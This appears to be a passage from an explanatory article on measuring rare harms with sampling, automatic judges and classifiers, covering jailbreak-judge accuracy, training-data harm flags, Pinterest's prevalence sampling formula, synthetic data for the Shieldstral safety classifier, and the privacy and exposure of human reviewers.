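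The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset of the labelled responses, half of them harmful and half harmless. On average, these judges did only slightly better than chance.

This result depends on how the responses were selected. Suppose 95 out of every 100 harmless responses are plain refusals that any judge recognizes, and StrongREJECT wrongly flags the other five. A second judge that guesses at random on those five would, on average, classify 97.5% of all harmless responses correctly, but only 50% of the ones that people labelled. The experiment is good evidence that a flagged response should not count as a successful attack until somebody checks it, but much weaker evidence about how well judges do on everything that models write.

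Multiplying a success rate by the judge's precision corrects only for false positives. Nobody read the responses that StrongREJECT classified as harmless, so the number of harmful responses it missed is unknown.

Using several judges did not solve the problem, because their errors were far from independent. For some kinds of request, almost all the judges agreed on the wrong answer. When all the other judges were wrong about a response, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%.

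### A flag that was wrong 97% of the time

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic classifier to score the harmfulness of documents in a language model's training data. The classifier gave 1.0% of documents the top score of 5, "severe". Claude Opus 4.6 rescored 975 of these and rated only 2.7% as severe and 61% as benign. The false alarms included domain-registration records, safety data sheets and source code. The 2.7% figure measures agreement between two models, and human reviewers might have reached a different one.

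Even so, this flag could help choose what to label. Another 3.7% of documents scored 3 or 4, and Claude rated three out of 1,000 of those as severe. Together these figures imply that about 0.04% of all documents were severe, assuming the classifier gave every severe document a score of at least 3. A document with the top score would then be about 70 times as likely to be severe as a random one. Finding 100 severe documents would take about 3,700 labels instead of about 260,000.

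Minder and colleagues did not check any documents with scores below 3, so they have no estimate of how many severe documents the classifier missed. If it missed many, severe documents are more common than 0.04% and the enrichment is less than 70-fold.

They could tolerate false alarms because a wrong flag only added an unnecessary comment to a harmless document. For Ash, each false alarm took up a clinician's time, so a flag precise enough for adding comments could be far too imprecise for Ash.

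### How platforms and AI companies measure rare harms

Online platforms have had to measure rare harms for longer than AI companies have. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) described how YouTube oversampled some videos for human review and reweighted the results to estimate how common violations were. Pinterest now does something similar every day, with a language model applying most of the labels.

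Dobi and colleagues publish Pinterest's formula. The chance of drawing an item is proportional to its weight,

w = C^ν (s^γ + ε)

where C is the number of times users saw the item that day and s is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection, and Pinterest sets both to 1. An item with twice as many views is therefore twice as likely to be drawn. The small constant ε keeps items with very low scores in the running, and an item with no score can receive the day's median.

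If the risk score were an accurate probability of violation and violations were rare, setting γ to about ½ would give the most precise estimate of prevalence, for the same reason that Neyman allocation uses the standard deviation. Setting γ to 1 finds more violations but can make the estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues recommend using the smallest γ that yields enough violations and checking that the effective sample size stays large enough.

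To draw m items without holding the whole day's list in memory, the system gives each item a random number U between 0 and 1, calculates −log(U)/w and keeps the m items with the smallest results. It also stores the largest of those m results as the cut-off τ. An item's selection probability is approximately 1 − exp(−wτ), so analysts can calculate the weights later.

The labels need correcting too. If the language model catches a share r of violations and wrongly marks a share f of harmless items, then

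true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

If the measured prevalence is 0.2%, r is 90% and f is 0.1%, the true prevalence is about 0.11%. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure and applies the correction once f reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. It estimates r and f from checks on items drawn with the same sampling design, because test items chosen for convenience could give misleading error rates.

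When the measured prevalence changes unexpectedly, the system relabels the sampled items, and experts review the items flagged as violations that most affected the estimate. This review can reveal false alarms but not violations that the language model missed.

Dobi and colleagues also found that prevalence was only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports. Reports can still supply training examples. VentureBeat's *Pinterest details the AI that powers its content moderation* describes an earlier Pinterest classifier trained on millions of human-reviewed items from user reports and model-based sampling.

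Two other papers from Pinterest deal with the cost of reliable labels. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes an expert-labelled reference set that the company uses to test its language-model labellers. An automated sampling method picks new items that widen the set's coverage. In *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing*, Xu, Paek and colleagues (2026) estimate prevalence from a surrogate because repeating the labelling for every version of a product under test would be too slow and expensive.

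Other companies publish less about their methods. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) found that only Facebook, YouTube and Snap published prevalence figures at the time. It also warned that a rise in post removals could reflect more hate speech, more moderation or a change of policy. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announces that AI will contribute to the prevalence figures in its next reports.

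Meta's *Precision* explains that the company also uses samples to estimate the precision of its enforcement decisions. That figure doesn't measure how much violating content stayed up.

OpenAI has published figures from two kinds of sample. It estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesirable responses in conversations about mental health by 65% in real traffic. Its experts found a 39% reduction when they compared models on a set of challenging conversations. The two comparisons are not equivalent, so sampling alone can't explain the difference. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that OpenAI chose its test conversations because existing models handled them badly, and that error rates on them do not represent average traffic.

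Of these companies, Pinterest comes closest to publishing its selection probabilities. It publishes the formula but keeps the risk scores and the absolute prevalence of sensitive violations confidential. The Ash and GitHub papers give enough counts for readers to calculate the probabilities. OpenAI and Meta publish results without the probabilities, so outsiders cannot reweight the samples or check the margins of error.

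### Synthetic and model-labelled training data

A developer can avoid much of this labelling by training a classifier on public datasets and on examples written by a language model. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) built a safety classifier this way in *Shieldstral*. It has 3 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, and answers yes-or-no questions such as "Does this content promote violence?" They trained it on 45.2 million text examples from public datasets, 4.4 million synthetic ones and 4.5 million examples with images.

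A language model made the synthetic examples by rewriting a harmless text so that it broke one rule but not a closely related one. For example, the new text might describe physical violence but not kidnapping. The model also wrote a question about each rule. The new text was a "yes" example for the first question and a "no" example for the second, which taught the classifier to tell similar rules apart.

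Shieldstral averaged an F1 of 84.9% on a collection of text benchmarks, matching a classifier with 20 billion parameters. The table shows how the synthetic examples affected Shieldstral's performance on rules it had not seen in training. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Training | Recall | Precision | F1 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 46% | 91% | 61% | about 8% |
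| Public and synthetic data | 95% | 76% | 84% | about 50% |
| Final mixture of models | 86% | 92% | 89% | about 12% |

Adding synthetic data more than doubled recall but produced many more false alarms. Calvi and colleagues removed most of the extra false alarms by averaging the parameters of three models, one trained only on public data. On Aegis v2, an established benchmark, the synthetic data reduced F1 from 88.5% to 87.1%.

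These results don't show how well the classifier would work on real traffic. Language models wrote and checked the test examples. About 62% of the examples were violations, and the rest were deliberately difficult non-violations. Ordinary conversations would probably cause far fewer false alarms, but when harm is rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate is too high for good precision.

Calvi and colleagues may also have removed some useful examples when they cleaned the public data, because they discarded examples when a language model disagreed with the existing label. Many of those labels were probably wrong, but others may have marked subtle harms that the language model failed to recognize. A classifier trained on the remaining examples could miss the same kinds of harm.

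Labels from a language model can teach a classifier to miss harms that depend on context. Before building their own method, Rahman and colleagues tested a much larger language model on 898 human-labelled GitHub conversations. It correctly identified all 696 non-toxic conversations but only 101 of the 202 toxic ones. A classifier trained on those labels would have learned to accept half of the toxic conversations.

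Synthetic data were also a poor substitute for real traffic in OpenAI's 2022 moderation filter. Language models have improved greatly since then, so that result may understate what synthetic data can do now. Slingshot still trained Ash's risk classifier on real usage data rather than on hypothetical examples written by developers, who are unlikely to think of a private code of shapes and colours.

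Large synthetic datasets can depend on a small amount of human judgement. Minder and colleagues generated 51.4 million short comments on training documents. To control their quality, six of the researchers wrote 120 reviews of 83 sample comments, then adjusted a language-model judge to match those reviews more closely. This raised agreement, corrected for chance, from 0.37 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then used the judge to help choose the model and instructions for the whole dataset, so any mistake it learned from those few reviews could affect millions of comments.

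Synthetic data can reduce the number of real transcripts that people label for training. But a company can't use it to measure how often harm occurs in its traffic or how much of that harm the classifier misses, because both depend on what users and models actually write. Estimating them still requires people to label some real conversations, including some that the classifier didn't flag.

### Privacy and the people who do the reading

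Flags reduce the number of private conversations people have to open. The psychologists opened 344 sessions, whereas finding 80 cases by random reading would require opening about 8,000 at the 1% rate in Ash's random sample. But flagged conversations are often the most sensitive. Almost a quarter of those 344 sessions contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury.

Stamatis and colleagues used only sessions from users who had agreed to share their data for research. They removed identifying details and did not publish the transcripts. Users who declined to share data could not be selected, and they may differ from other users in how distressed they are or how much they trust the chatbot. Because the transcripts are private, outside researchers cannot check the labels.

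Enrichment makes reviewers read about suicidal thoughts and self-injury more often. About one in 100 random Ash sessions would include either, compared with about one in two sessions chosen under the December rule. Stamatis and colleagues report that there were more flags in September than clinicians could keep reviewing, but they don't report how the reading affected the clinicians.

Mixing unflagged transcripts into the queue would make the work less intense and help measure what the flag misses, but reviewers would have to read more to find each harmful example. Using a language model for the routine labels spares people much of the exposure to harmful material. At Pinterest, it also made labelling about 15 times faster and cut the cost by more than 90%. The experts who check the model's mistakes still see difficult material, since the items it wrongly marks as violations are usually borderline.
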